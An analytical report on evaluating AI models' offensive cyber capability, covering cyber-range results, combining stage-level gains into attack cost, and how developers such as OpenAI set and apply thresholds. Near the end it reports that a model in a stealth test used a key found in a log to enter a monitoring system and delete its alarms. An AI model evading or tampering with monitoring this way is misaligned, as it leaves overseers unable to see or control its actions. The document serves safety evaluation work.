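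The lack of defenders is probably the larger gap. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigated or responded to alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time on networks without defenders, and between 0% and 55% of the time after the researchers added AI defenders. In one scenario, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines, and in another it tripled the time the attacker needed. The best model in that study was Claude Opus 4.6, so the figures don't show how well a defender would hold off GPT-6.2 Astra. But they are a good reason not to assume that a 100% success rate would hold at a company with a competent security team.

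Other simplifications made Zero Energy easier than a real network. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network's small size could have helped or hindered the models, since it gave them less to search but fewer ways in. AISI calls the result a floor on the models' abilities because better software, a larger budget or a human helper could improve it. That seems right for the tasks in the range, but the result isn't a floor for stages the range left out.

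### The Cyber Weapon Index

In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the American defence contractor Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models. Each model attacked a company network both with and without a stolen login. Booz Allen scored how far each model got through seven stages, from reconnaissance to full control, using the network's logs instead of the model's account of what it had done.

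With a stolen login, Claude Mythos took full control in every attempt. It was also the only model to succeed without one. Three others reached full control at least once, presumably with the login. About two-thirds of the models could reliably get into the network without a login, but most of them stalled later. In this network, the main obstacle for most models was turning access into control, which is what Zero Energy tested. GPT-5.6 Sol got as far as moving between machines in Booz Allen's test, which fits its failure on Zero Energy.

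The company's Cyber Weapon Index averages this score with a second one for finding flaws in software:

CWI = (vulnerability research score + kill chain score) / 2

The average hides the result that matters most for linking the stages. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 46 on the index and Muse Spark 1.1 scores 38, although Muse Spark took full control of the network and Sol didn't. Sol ranks higher because it was better at finding flaws. That could be a fair ranking of general hacking skill, but a threshold for complete attacks would need to treat the scores for finding flaws and taking over the network separately.

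Booz Allen first tested the models without supporting software, to measure what each could do alone. It then paired a Claude Sonnet model with an attack harness, software that supplies tools and memory and helps the model recover from failures. The combination rivalled Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that the ranking meant little after that. The result is much the same as Singer's, but with newer models, and it suggests that developers should test a model with the best harness an attacker could plausibly get.

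Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. Booz Allen (2026) announced the index together with a new product for defending against autonomous AI attackers. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* repeats the company's claim that its defensive methods cut such attackers' success by more than 95%. The company also urges the United States to expand its AI capabilities for attack and defence, which is the kind of work it sells. Its measurements deserve more trust than its forecasts, such as the prediction that most models would be able to complete the whole chain within six months. AISI has no product to sell, and its results at least support the claim that some models can now turn a foothold into control of a network.

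### When a range result should override stage scores

Completing a range should override a model's low score on any stage the range required. A model that fails most exploitation puzzles but exploits its way through a network can evidently exploit flaws, so the puzzles were either a poor test or badly run. The evaluator still needs to read the record of the run to check that the model didn't avoid the stage. In Zero Energy, for example, a model could succeed without ever attacking the outward-facing machines.

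A failure should carry much less weight, because a model may run out of budget or get stuck on one step that a human attacker could do for it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do, and AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions. Mythos Preview's first attempts at Cooling Tower, an AISI range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, failed because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Those attempts therefore showed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI later reported that the version released to Anthropic's partners had completed the range in three of ten attempts.

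Repeated failures to link the stages are better evidence that a model is below a threshold if the evaluator used a generous budget and a good harness, and if the threshold concerns attackers who couldn't help the model. If the threshold concerns a skilled gang, high scores on the expensive stages should still count, because the gang can link the stages itself.

For stages that the range didn't cover, the separate scores are still the best evidence. An analyst could likewise use GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 as the cost of the part of an attack that Zero Energy tested, and separately estimate the cost of getting in, staying hidden from a security team and using the access.

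## Combining gains at single stages into one measure

Suppose a model makes weaponization free and helps with nothing else. On the average figures from DeepMind's survey, a gang that pays for every stage would see its cost per attack fall by a factor of about 1.6. A novice who could already do everything except write an exploit could now attack, but one who also can't move through a network would gain nothing. The test result is the same in all three cases, so an analyst who wants one figure for the whole attack has to choose a rule for combining the stages, and each rule rests on a different assumption about what limits the attacker.

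### Adding up the costs

The simplest rule is to add the costs of the stages. If a stage takes a share *s* of an attack's cost, and a model makes that stage *k* times cheaper, the whole attack becomes this many times cheaper:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. In 1967, Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on many of them at once. *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) attributes the formula to his successors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to AI-assisted work, where routine tasks are the part that speeds up. However large *k* gets, the gain can't exceed 1 / (1 − s).

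The table starts with the most expensive stage in DeepMind's survey and sets the cost of one more stage to zero in each row. The survey's shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so they are scaled down to total 100%.

| Stages that become free | Share of cost | Whole attack becomes cheaper by |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 1.6 times |
| and reconnaissance | 55% | 2.2 times |
| and actions on objectives | 72% | 3.6 times |
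| and exploitation | 82% | 5.6 times |
| and delivery | 90% | 10.5 times |

For an attack to become ten times cheaper, stages that account for 90% of its cost would therefore have to become free, which here means five of the seven. Further progress at a single stage also soon makes little difference. If weaponization becomes ten times cheaper, the whole attack becomes 1.5 times cheaper, and making weaponization free would only raise this to 1.6.

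But the averages hide some large gains. If weaponization makes up 90% of the cost of one attack and none of another, free weaponization makes the first attack ten times cheaper and doesn't change the second. Applying the formula to the average share, 45%, would show attacks becoming only 1.8 times cheaper. A developer worried about severe harm needs to know about the first attack, so it should apply the formula to each attack before averaging.

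Amdahl's law, as usually written, leaves out the time it takes to pass work between stages. Amdahl did mention this kind of overhead, which he called housekeeping. For an attacker, housekeeping is the time a person spends briefing the model, checking its output and carrying the results to the next stage.

The time lost in switching between model and person depends on which stages the model can do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary production as a sequence of steps and found that the gains from AI depend on both how many steps suit AI and how those steps cluster. A hypothetical attack has seven stages that each take a person ten days. A model can do four of them instantly, but each switch between model and person takes two days. If the model does the first four stages, the attack needs one switch and takes 32 days. If it does every other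 stage, starting with the first, the attack needs six switches and takes 42 days. Subtracting only the time saved at each stage from the original 70 days gives 30 days in both cases.

### Multiplying the chances of success

Adding costs assumes that the attacker eventually completes every stage. If the question is how often attacks succeed, the rule is to multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here *P* is the chance that the whole attack succeeds, and each *p* is the chance of completing a stage, given that the attacker has completed the ones before it. Raising one stage's *p* from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the whole attack nine times as likely to succeed, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 makes it only 1.125 times as likely. These ratios are the same whatever the chances at the other stages, as long as those chances stay fixed.

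Multiplying gives the most weight to stages where attackers usually fail, while adding gives the most weight to stages where they spend the most.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* multiplies across ATT&CK tactics, which serve as the stages in its nine attack scenarios. Overall, AI helped most with running malicious code, causing the final damage and getting in. The pattern varied a lot between scenarios, and most of the estimates came from a language model playing various experts, so the results are weak evidence about which stages matter. The method is sound if the estimates are good.

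A comparison with a real test gives some reason to doubt the estimates. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiplied the estimated chances of success in eight phases of an attack that takes over a company's network and got 0.084. By then, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in the first evaluation. This direct measurement of 0.60 is about seven times the product. The researchers did not resolve the disagreement and used the range result.

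Part of the gap arises because the two figures describe different attacks. AISI gave the model network access and didn't ask it to carry out extortion. Leaving out the phases for getting in and for causing damage or making money raises the product to 0.17. The phase figures also came from a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, some of which presumably defend themselves, while nobody defended the range. Even so, 0.17 is far below 0.60, and someone using only the stage estimates would have badly underrated the model on this test.

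An analyst can also combine chances with costs. If a failure sends the attacker back to the start, the expected cost of one successful attack is:

(c₁ + p₁ × c₂ + p₁ × p₂ × c₃ + …) / P

where each *c* is the cost of trying a stage once. Suppose an attack has two stages that cost $10,000 each, and one of them works only one time in ten. If the unreliable stage comes first, a success costs $110,000, because the attacker pays for the second stage only once. If it comes second, a success costs $200,000. Doubling the reliability of the weak stage saves $50,000 in the first case and $100,000 in the second. Help with a late stage can thus be worth twice as much as the same help with an early one.

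### The weakest link

The skill an attack requires is set by its hardest step, while the money it requires is the total across all its steps. An attack with ten easy steps is therefore still easy. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) sets out how different quantities combine in an attack tree, a diagram of the steps an attacker must complete and the alternatives available.

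| Quantity | Steps that are all necessary | Alternative routes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Add them | Take the cheapest |
| Chance of success | Multiply them | Take the likeliest |
| Time, if steps can overlap | Take the longest | Take the fastest |
| Skill required | Take the highest | Take the lowest |

For skill, then, only the hardest necessary step counts:

K = max(k₁, k₂, …, kₙ)

Suppose the four steps of an attack require skill levels of 3, 9, 4 and 7 out of 10. An attacker then needs a skill level of 9 to complete the attack. If a model lowers the 9 to 2, the attack requires only 7, and more people can carry it out. If the model instead lowers the other three steps to 1, the attack still requires 9, and nobody new can carry it out. The average skill level falls from 5.75 to 4 in the first case and to 3 in the second, so a measure based on the average would wrongly rate the second case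 as more dangerous.

In *O-Ring Automation*, the economists Gans and Goldfarb (2026) make a similar complaint about measures of how far AI threatens jobs. They object to averaging over tasks when the quality of the whole product depends on the quality of each task. In that case, automating one task changes the value of automating the rest. They recommend looking at the structure of the bottlenecks.

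Under the weakest-link rule, risk rises in jumps. A model can improve for years at every stage but one without enabling any new attackers, until an improvement at the remaining stage makes the whole attack possible. An evaluator who uses this rule should therefore report how many stages still block the attacker. A model that leaves one stage blocked needs much closer monitoring than one that leaves four, even though neither yet makes the attack possible.

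The rule is too strict for attackers who can get past their weakest stage by hiring help or buying tools. It fits attackers who can't, such as the well-funded but unskilled terrorist in Haga's attacker profiles, assuming nobody will sell him the skill.

### A weighted score

The adding rule can also produce a score for a model. The analyst multiplies the cut in each stage's cost, *r*, by the stage's share of the total, *w*, and adds the results:

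D = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₙ × rₙ

DeepMind published shares from its survey and success rates from its 2025 trial of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it did not publish cost reductions. The table uses the success rates in their place, only for illustration.

| Skill tested | Success rate | Stage it stands for | Share of cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 40% | Installation, command and control | 9.60% | 3.8 points |
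| Malware development | 30% | Weaponization | 35.94% | 10.8 points |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | Reconnaissance | 19.20% | 2.1 points |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | Exploitation | 9.82% | 0.6 points |
| No matching skill score | – | Delivery, actions on objectives | 25.90% | 0 points |

The weighted total is about 17%, compared with 22% for a plain average of the four success rates. Weighting lowers the score because the model did best at operational security, which represents two stages that take attackers little effort.

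The score is sensitive to small changes in the test results and to the analyst's choices. More than half of it comes from malware development, where apparently three of ten challenges were solved. Solving a fourth would have raised the score to 21%. The match between skills and stages is also debatable, since weaponization includes writing exploits. Using the exploitation rate for weaponization instead lowers the score to 9%. Leaving out the two stages without a skill score, which count as zero saving in the table, raises the score to 23%. An analyst could defend any of these choices, and whether the score crosses a 20% threshold would depend on which one the developer made.

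A more basic objection is that a success rate isn't a cost cut. The two can differ in either direction:

- *The cut can be much smaller.* A model that solves three tasks out of ten probably solves the easy ones. If those take a person one day each and the other seven take ten days each, the model saves 3 days out of 73, or 4%.
- *The cut can be much larger.* If attempts are cheap and software can check the results, even a model that succeeds once in 75 attempts can save the attacker most of a professional's fee.

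*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) offers a better measure, the expected cost of getting one correct solution. This is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works, and the analyst compares it with what a human expert would charge. The attacker uses whichever is cheaper, so a useless model saves nothing. An evaluator could calculate the saving for every task and put it into the formula as *r*.

The result would still depend on whether the task produces what the attacker needs. A model may find a suspected flaw in a program for a few dollars, but a test that stops there will overstate the saving, because the attacker still has to find out whether the flaw is real and make the exploit work reliably on other people's machines. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns against assuming that the price of a finished exploit chain falls to the cost of running the model.

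### DeepMind's score and the price index

Rodriguez and colleagues proposed a "cost differential score" to combine gains at single stages into one figure for each model, but they gave no formula. As part of their benchmark, they list weights for attackers' techniques based on how common each technique is. These weights would produce a different score from cost shares, since attackers may use a technique constantly because it is cheap.

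The comparison with inflation suggests a possible formula. The evaluator would estimate the cost of the same basket of attacks with and without the model. The main choice is how much weight to give each attack, as these invented figures show.

| Attack | Cost without the model | Cost with it | Fall | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing campaign | $1,000 | $200 | 80% | 100,000 |
| Ransomware attack | $50,000 | $30,000 | 40% | 1,000 |
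| Zero-day attack on infrastructure | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | 10% | 5 |

If the percentage fall in each attack's cost counts equally, the overall fall is 43%. The total cost of one attack of each type falls by 11%, because the zero-day attack makes up nearly all of that total. Weighting the attacks by what attackers spend on each in a year, as consumer price indices weight goods by household spending, gives a fall of 65%, most of it from phishing.

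DeepMind's survey has the same problem. If each attack counts equally, free weaponization makes attacks 1.6 times cheaper, as in the first table. If the analyst instead adds up the average dollar cost of each stage, the figure is only 1.3, because the enormous cost of SolarWinds' last stage dominates the total. Leaving SolarWinds out of that stage's average raises the figure to 2.7. The dollar figures are rough, because the averages may not all cover the same attacks. These results differ by about a factor of two, which is too much for a threshold.

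The DeepMind team published a heatmap instead of a score. It plots six archetypes against the seven stages, with shading to show where current models might reduce costs. It has no numbers, and the team don't explain how they got from four success rates to 42 shaded cells. A developer can't compare shading with a threshold, so anyone who wants to use the method for that comparison has to supply a formula and defend its weights.

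### Alternative routes

Every rule so far assumes that the attacker follows one chain, but most attackers can choose among several. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that the attacker must complete every step of a route but needs only one route to work. For costs, the analyst should therefore add up the steps in each route and take the lowest total.

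Suppose an attacker can get into a company through a software flaw for $60,000 or by deceiving an employee for $40,000, and the rest of the attack costs $20,000. The cheapest attack uses deception and costs $60,000 in total. An AI model that halves the cost of using the flaw lowers the cost of the cheapest attack by 17%, to $50,000. An analyst who studied only the software route would report a fall of 38%, and one who studied only the deception route would report none.

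Savings on alternative routes also overlap. In this example, halving the cost of the flaw saves $10,000 and halving the cost of deception saves $20,000, but doing both saves only $20,000 because the attacker uses just one route. A score that adds the two savings together overstates the total by $10,000.

Price statisticians have long struggled with the fact that a fixed basket of goods overstates the rise in shoppers' cost of living, because shoppers switch to whatever has become relatively cheap. Attackers also switch to relatively cheap methods, so a fixed basket of attacks will understate how much the cost of harming a given target has fallen.

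For chances of success, the answer depends on whether the attacker can try more than once, a distinction that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* builds into its scenarios. If deception works 30% of the time and the flaw works 20% of the time, an attacker who can try both independently gets in 44% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44

If a model raises the flaw's chance to 30%, this attacker succeeds 51% of the time. An attacker who gets only one try still has a 30% chance.

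One step can also serve several purposes. For example, stealing an administrator's password can let an attacker both open a server and turn off the backups. Budde and Stoelinga show that working up an attack tree one branch at a time can count such a step twice and so overstate the attack's cost. With seven stages and a few routes, an analyst can avoid this by listing every complete attack and calculating the cost of each separately.

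### Gains that come together

A model rarely improves at only one stage, because better coding helps with malware, exploits and the scripts an intruder runs inside a network. This matters little for measuring costs, because savings at different stages add up, but it matters a lot for chances of success, which multiply. If an attack has five stages that each succeed 50% of the time, raising one stage to 80% produces 1.6 times as many successful attacks, and raising all five produces about 10.5 times as many. Separate reports on the five stages would each find only the 1.6-fold gain, which might not cause alarm.

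Success at different stages also tends to be correlated, because some victims are weak everywhere. Suppose half of all companies are badly defended, and each of five stages works 90% of the time at those companies and 30% of the time at the rest. Each stage then works 60% of the time on average, and multiplying the five averages gives 8%. The true chance that all five stages succeed is 30%, and nearly all of those successes are at the badly defended companies. The product is too low because an attacker who gets through the first stage is probably inside a badly defended company, where the next stage is easier than average.

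The multiplication rule avoids this error if every estimate is conditional on earlier success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* asks experts for conditional estimates and ties each one to a model's benchmark score, which captures some of the shared improvement. Each simulated attack uses a single expert's estimates throughout, so that a generally pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. These precautions are sensible, but people find conditional estimates hard to make. A success rate measured on a cyber range avoids this difficulty for the stages the range covers.

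### Many small attacks and one large one

A total for all attacks tends to reflect the common ones. Anterola and colleagues estimated that a model like Claude Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion in extra harm per year if anyone could use it through an ordinary public service. Phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against smaller firms account for almost $50 billion of that total. Zero-day attacks, supply-chain attacks, infrastructure attacks and national-scale intrusions together account for about $0.25 billion.

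These figures are illustrative. The team divided a global estimate of cybercrime losses using their own judgment, and they assumed the model would give little help with the most sophisticated attacks. They also point out that common attacks dominate because of how they divided the losses. The exercise does show how insensitive such a total can be. The estimate would still be $49.9 billion for a model that never completed The Last Ones, and learning to take over a company network would raise it by only about a third.

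The invented price index has the same limitation. If the price of the infrastructure attack fell from $1,000,000 to $90,000 instead of to $900,000, a gang with $100,000 could afford it, but the spending-weighted index would move only from 65% to 67%.

An analyst would catch this change by measuring cost and damage separately, as *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) does. For each budget, the analyst finds the most damaging attack the attacker can afford. Say the ransomware attack does $4 million of damage and the infrastructure attack does $3 billion. With $100,000, an attacker could originally do at most $4 million of damage. After the larger fall in price, the same budget covers the infrastructure attack, so the maximum rises to $3 billion. Since capability thresholds mostly concern severe harm, the maximum damage at each budget seems a better basis for them than any average over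 the basket.

### From cheaper attacks to more harm

A correct figure for cost still doesn't say how many more attacks there will be. Criminals who attack in bulk have to make a profit on average, as *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues in explaining why most internet users come to no harm each year. Some bank accounts would open to anyone who knew the name of the owner's dog, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts are worth. Such an attack makes sense only if:

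p × G > c

where *p* is the chance of success per attempt, *G* is the gain from a success and *c* is the cost of an attempt. Suppose one victim in 1,000 pays $200, so an attempt brings in 20 cents on average. If an attempt costs $1, nobody bothers. A model that halves the cost changes nothing. A model that cuts it by 90% makes every potential victim worth attacking. The relation between cost and harm can therefore have a sharp step in it, and the analyst needs to know how far an attack currently is from breaking even. Two attacks with the same percentage saving can be on opposite sides of that step.

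Spies don't need to make a profit, and their main limit may be staff. Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, applies here because people given faster tools often take on more work instead of finishing the old work sooner. Based on the survey's averages, a state team that no longer spent time on weaponization or reconnaissance could run about 2.2 times as many operations with the same staff, if it had enough targets worth the effort.

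The size of the response is very uncertain. When nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about chances of success. More attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor to the change in risk in any of the paper's nine scenarios. A language model supplied most of those estimates, and the rationale it gave was that attackers would lack the infrastructure for more attempts and would risk getting caught. The estimates date from 2025, and the rise in attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in autumn 2026 suggests that they were too low, at least for simple attacks. Some researchers also estimate expected harm in money or lives, which requires a figure for this response.

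### Matching the rule to the threat

No single rule works for every attacker, so the choice should follow from whom the threshold is meant to stop.

| Threat | Rule that fits best |
|---|---|
| A competent gang or state team that could already mount the attack | Add the costs along each route and take the cheapest |
| A novice who can't hire help or buy tools | Weakest link: find the hardest stage that remains |
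| A model attacking without human help | Multiply conditional chances, or use the success rate from a range |
| Fraud and other attacks in bulk | Compare the cost of an attempt with its average gain |
| A rare, catastrophic attack | Find the worst damage each budget can buy, and keep it out of any average |

A weighted score is still useful for tracking change between models. If a developer fixes the basket, weights and tests in advance, a rise in the score is a reasonable sign that attacks are getting cheaper, even if the level of the score means little. The score works less well as a trigger, because a large gain for one kind of attacker can change the total only slightly.

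Many thresholds are meant to cover both novices and skilled groups. These require at least two calculations, which the developer shouldn't average. A model may remove a novice's last obstacle while saving a skilled gang almost nothing, or halve the gang's costs without helping the novice. Either result could be serious enough to need safeguards, which is a reason to write a threshold that is crossed when any one of its conditions is met.

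## Writing the threshold and judging whether a model has crossed it

The Frontier Model Forum compared six developers' cyber thresholds in February 2026, and only OpenAI uses the word "bottleneck". The others describe skills, kinds of attacker, outcomes or amounts of harm. An evaluator who has tested a model on each stage of the attack chain therefore has to interpret the results before comparing them with almost any published threshold.

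### What each threshold asks for

| Developer and level | What the model must do | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help find new, high-value flaws and automate exploiting them | Moderately skilled | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated | Not stated |
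| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a company network from start to finish | None needed | A large network protected by best practice |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find critical zero-days and reliably exploit them before defenders can patch them | None needed | Popular, well-secured software |
| Microsoft, High | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure |
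| Microsoft, Critical | Help a novice exploit major flaws, or help experts carry out new strategies | Low skill, or expert and well funded | Hardened, in the experts' case |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations or the finding and exploiting of important flaws | Not stated | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None needed | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets |

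Google's wording is unchanged in version 3.1 of its framework, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and was still using the framework's definition of Critical in September 2026. The other four developers' wordings come from the Forum's February 2026 list and may have changed since.

Meta also has a Cyber 3 level, which covers widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams. The only other level that mentions deceiving people is Microsoft's Medium, two levels below its highest. A model could become extremely good at phishing without clearly crossing most of these thresholds.

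### One stage or the whole attack

Stage scores are most useful for Amazon's threshold, which concerns finding and exploiting flaws. A model could cross it even if it were very bad at moving through a network. Meta's Cyber 1 requires the model to complete the attack, so a model that scores well at six stages but can't get through the seventh doesn't cross it. Anthropic's threshold gives three examples joined by "or": finding chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. Of the six thresholds, only Anthropic's mentions stealth.

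OpenAI's Critical level is the most surprising, because a model can reach the top of the scale on zero-day exploits alone. The reusability of exploits justifies this better than cost does. On the averages in DeepMind's survey, making weaponization free would make a whole attack only 1.6 times cheaper. But an exploit for a popular browser works against everyone who uses that version, while a stolen password gives access to one company. A single-stage threshold makes sense if attackers can use that stage's output against many victims and few people can produce it today.

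The choice between "or" and "and" also affects how often a developer misjudges a model. Suppose a developer has three tests with independent errors, and each test misses one in ten dangerous models and wrongly flags one in ten harmless ones. An "and" rule, which requires all three tests to flag a model, will miss 27% of dangerous models, while an "or" rule, which requires only one, will wrongly flag 27% of harmless models. Since these thresholds concern severe harm, a false alarm is usually less serious than a miss, which favours "or".

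Joining a threshold's conditions with "or" makes it harder to show that a model is below the threshold. The developer needs evidence that the model meets none of the conditions, because a model that fails badly at one may still meet another.

### Which attacker, target and baseline

Amazon describes its attacker as someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security, which helps because an evaluator could recruit security students for a trial. Microsoft's Critical level covers both novices and well-funded experts, so it is a partial exception to the Forum's remark that developers rarely consider highly skilled attackers.

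OpenAI and Meta mostly avoid the question by asking what the model can automate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High wording vague and points out that AI might greatly help human attackers before it automates anything. The wording allows for this because a model can reach High by removing bottlenecks, "including" by the two kinds of automation. In practice, OpenAI has tested for those two. In November 2025, its Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the evidence, recommended that the company consider looking at other ways a model could cause harm.

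Amazon measures uplift against "other publicly available research or tools", which could include rivals' models. Google measures it against a world without generative AI. Google's baseline suits a threshold better because it stays fixed.

Google considers rivals later, when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to conclude that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is logical for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The framework partly acknowledges this problem by saying that some safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

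### How much uplift is significant

Developers call the required uplift "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that they must still judge for themselves how much that is. A company could avoid these words by setting a risk threshold, such as a maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophic attack. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to actual harm than the amount of computing used to train a model.

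Google calls its threshold a capability level but defines it by the harm that would follow. This gives some reason for setting the level where it is, but Google doesn't put a figure on "severe". "Expected harm" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a slightly higher chance of one disaster or many ordinary frauds that add up to the same total. Results for the stages of an attack would count very differently under the two readings, because phishing matters a great deal for ordinary fraud and perhaps very little for a single disaster.

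### Judgement or a fixed rule

The Forum wants developers to weigh all the evidence together, but admits nobody yet knows which combination of results would be enough to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Google likewise says its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

OpenAI's results on ExploitBench show why a person should look beyond the scores. The benchmark tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different published flaw from memory. A fixed rule would have counted this as a full success, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that such recall may have inflated the score.

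OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether the model could evade detection. The model set off too many alarms, but it found a key in a log file, used it to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alarms and finished the task. After OpenAI closed the loophole, the model failed, which is the official result. Anyone worried about stealth would also want to know that the model had deleted the alarms.

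The main objection to judgement is that the judges work for a company that wants to sell the model. Outsiders also can't tell which piece of evidence decided a verdict, so they can't predict the next one or compare companies. A panel that sees each new model do slightly better than the last may gradually require more capability before it calls a model dangerous.

A fixed rule avoids most of this, but it stops being useful as models improve. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both of the tests it was using for its High threshold because models had saturated them.

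A developer could combine a fixed rule with a panel's judgment by publishing the rule before testing and letting the panel override it only to add safeguards, not to waive any that the rule requires. If a test turned out to be broken, the developer would have to fix it and run it again. Some harmless models would get unnecessary safeguards, but commercial pressure would have much less influence on the verdict.

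### How OpenAI decided that a model was High

OpenAI's decisions are the easiest to follow because the company has published a series of them under the same wording.

| Model | Date | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Not High | Too inconsistent |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Not High | Too inconsistent |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Treated as High | Passed all three tests |
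| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | High, not Critical | No working critical-severity exploit against hardened software |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | Zero-day exploits against a hardened browser and operating system |

In November 2025, OpenAI studied past incidents in which attackers had caused severe harm by either of the two routes in its definition. It concluded that every one had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, running a whole attack towards a goal, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It matched each skill to a test, using professional-level CTFs, its own cyber range, and CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. A model had to do very well on all three tests before OpenAI would consider it High.

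OpenAI had therefore turned an either/or threshold into a test that required all three skills. A model that could find and exploit important flaws but couldn't run an attack would seem to meet the second half of the definition, yet it would fail the range and OpenAI would judge it below High. The incidents show that an attacker needs all three skills, but they don't really justify requiring all three from the model, because a skilled gang could get one from the model and supply the other two itself.

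GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on a capture-the-flag (CTF) test, up from 27% for GPT-5 three months earlier, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI still judged that the model's CTF performance and consistency fell short of its High threshold. In separate testing, Irregular reported that the model solved none of six hard challenges and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considered "the totality of the evidence" and recommended against classifying the model as High. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model might reach that threshold.

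OpenAI described the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as "very capable" in cybersecurity but still not High, explaining that it lacked the necessary consistency. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* supports this, finding the model strong on individual problems but unreliable at putting them in sequence.

GPT-5.3-Codex then passed all three tests, but it was barely more consistent than GPT-5.2-Codex, scoring 90% on CVE-Bench compared with 87%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be luck. If OpenAI used CVE-Bench to decide whether a model was consistent enough, the line between High and not High fell between those two scores.

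The cyber range is better evidence of a real change. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. But OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the range can't show whether the model succeeds consistently either. Irregular found little or no improvement at finding and exploiting flaws, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage challenges in CyScenarioBench.

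OpenAI described strong results on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, and said it was treating the model as High because it could no longer rule out that level. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was less careful, calling the model the first that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

The precaution was sensible, but it changed the purpose of the tests. OpenAI had designed them to show that a model was below High, not to prove that a model that passed them had reached it. Once being unable to rule out High capability was enough to trigger safeguards, passing all three tests became the threshold in practice. A developer that works this way should say so in the threshold itself, because being unable to rule out a capability is a very different standard from demonstrating it.

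### From High to Critical

In June 2026, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) uses one test for that level, an open-ended search for flaws in widely used, hardened software. Sol worked for days at a time, found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control over the program it was attacking, but it never produced a complete, working exploit of critical severity. OpenAI concluded that two smaller models were also below Critical because they had done worse on easier tests. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) kept the High designation.

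That is decent evidence against the first condition for Critical, which is about zero-day exploits. It is weaker evidence against the second, which is about carrying out new kinds of attack when given a general goal, because a model might do that with stolen passwords and badly configured machines instead of zero-day exploits. OpenAI reports that Sol could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets, but it lists no test specifically for the second condition.

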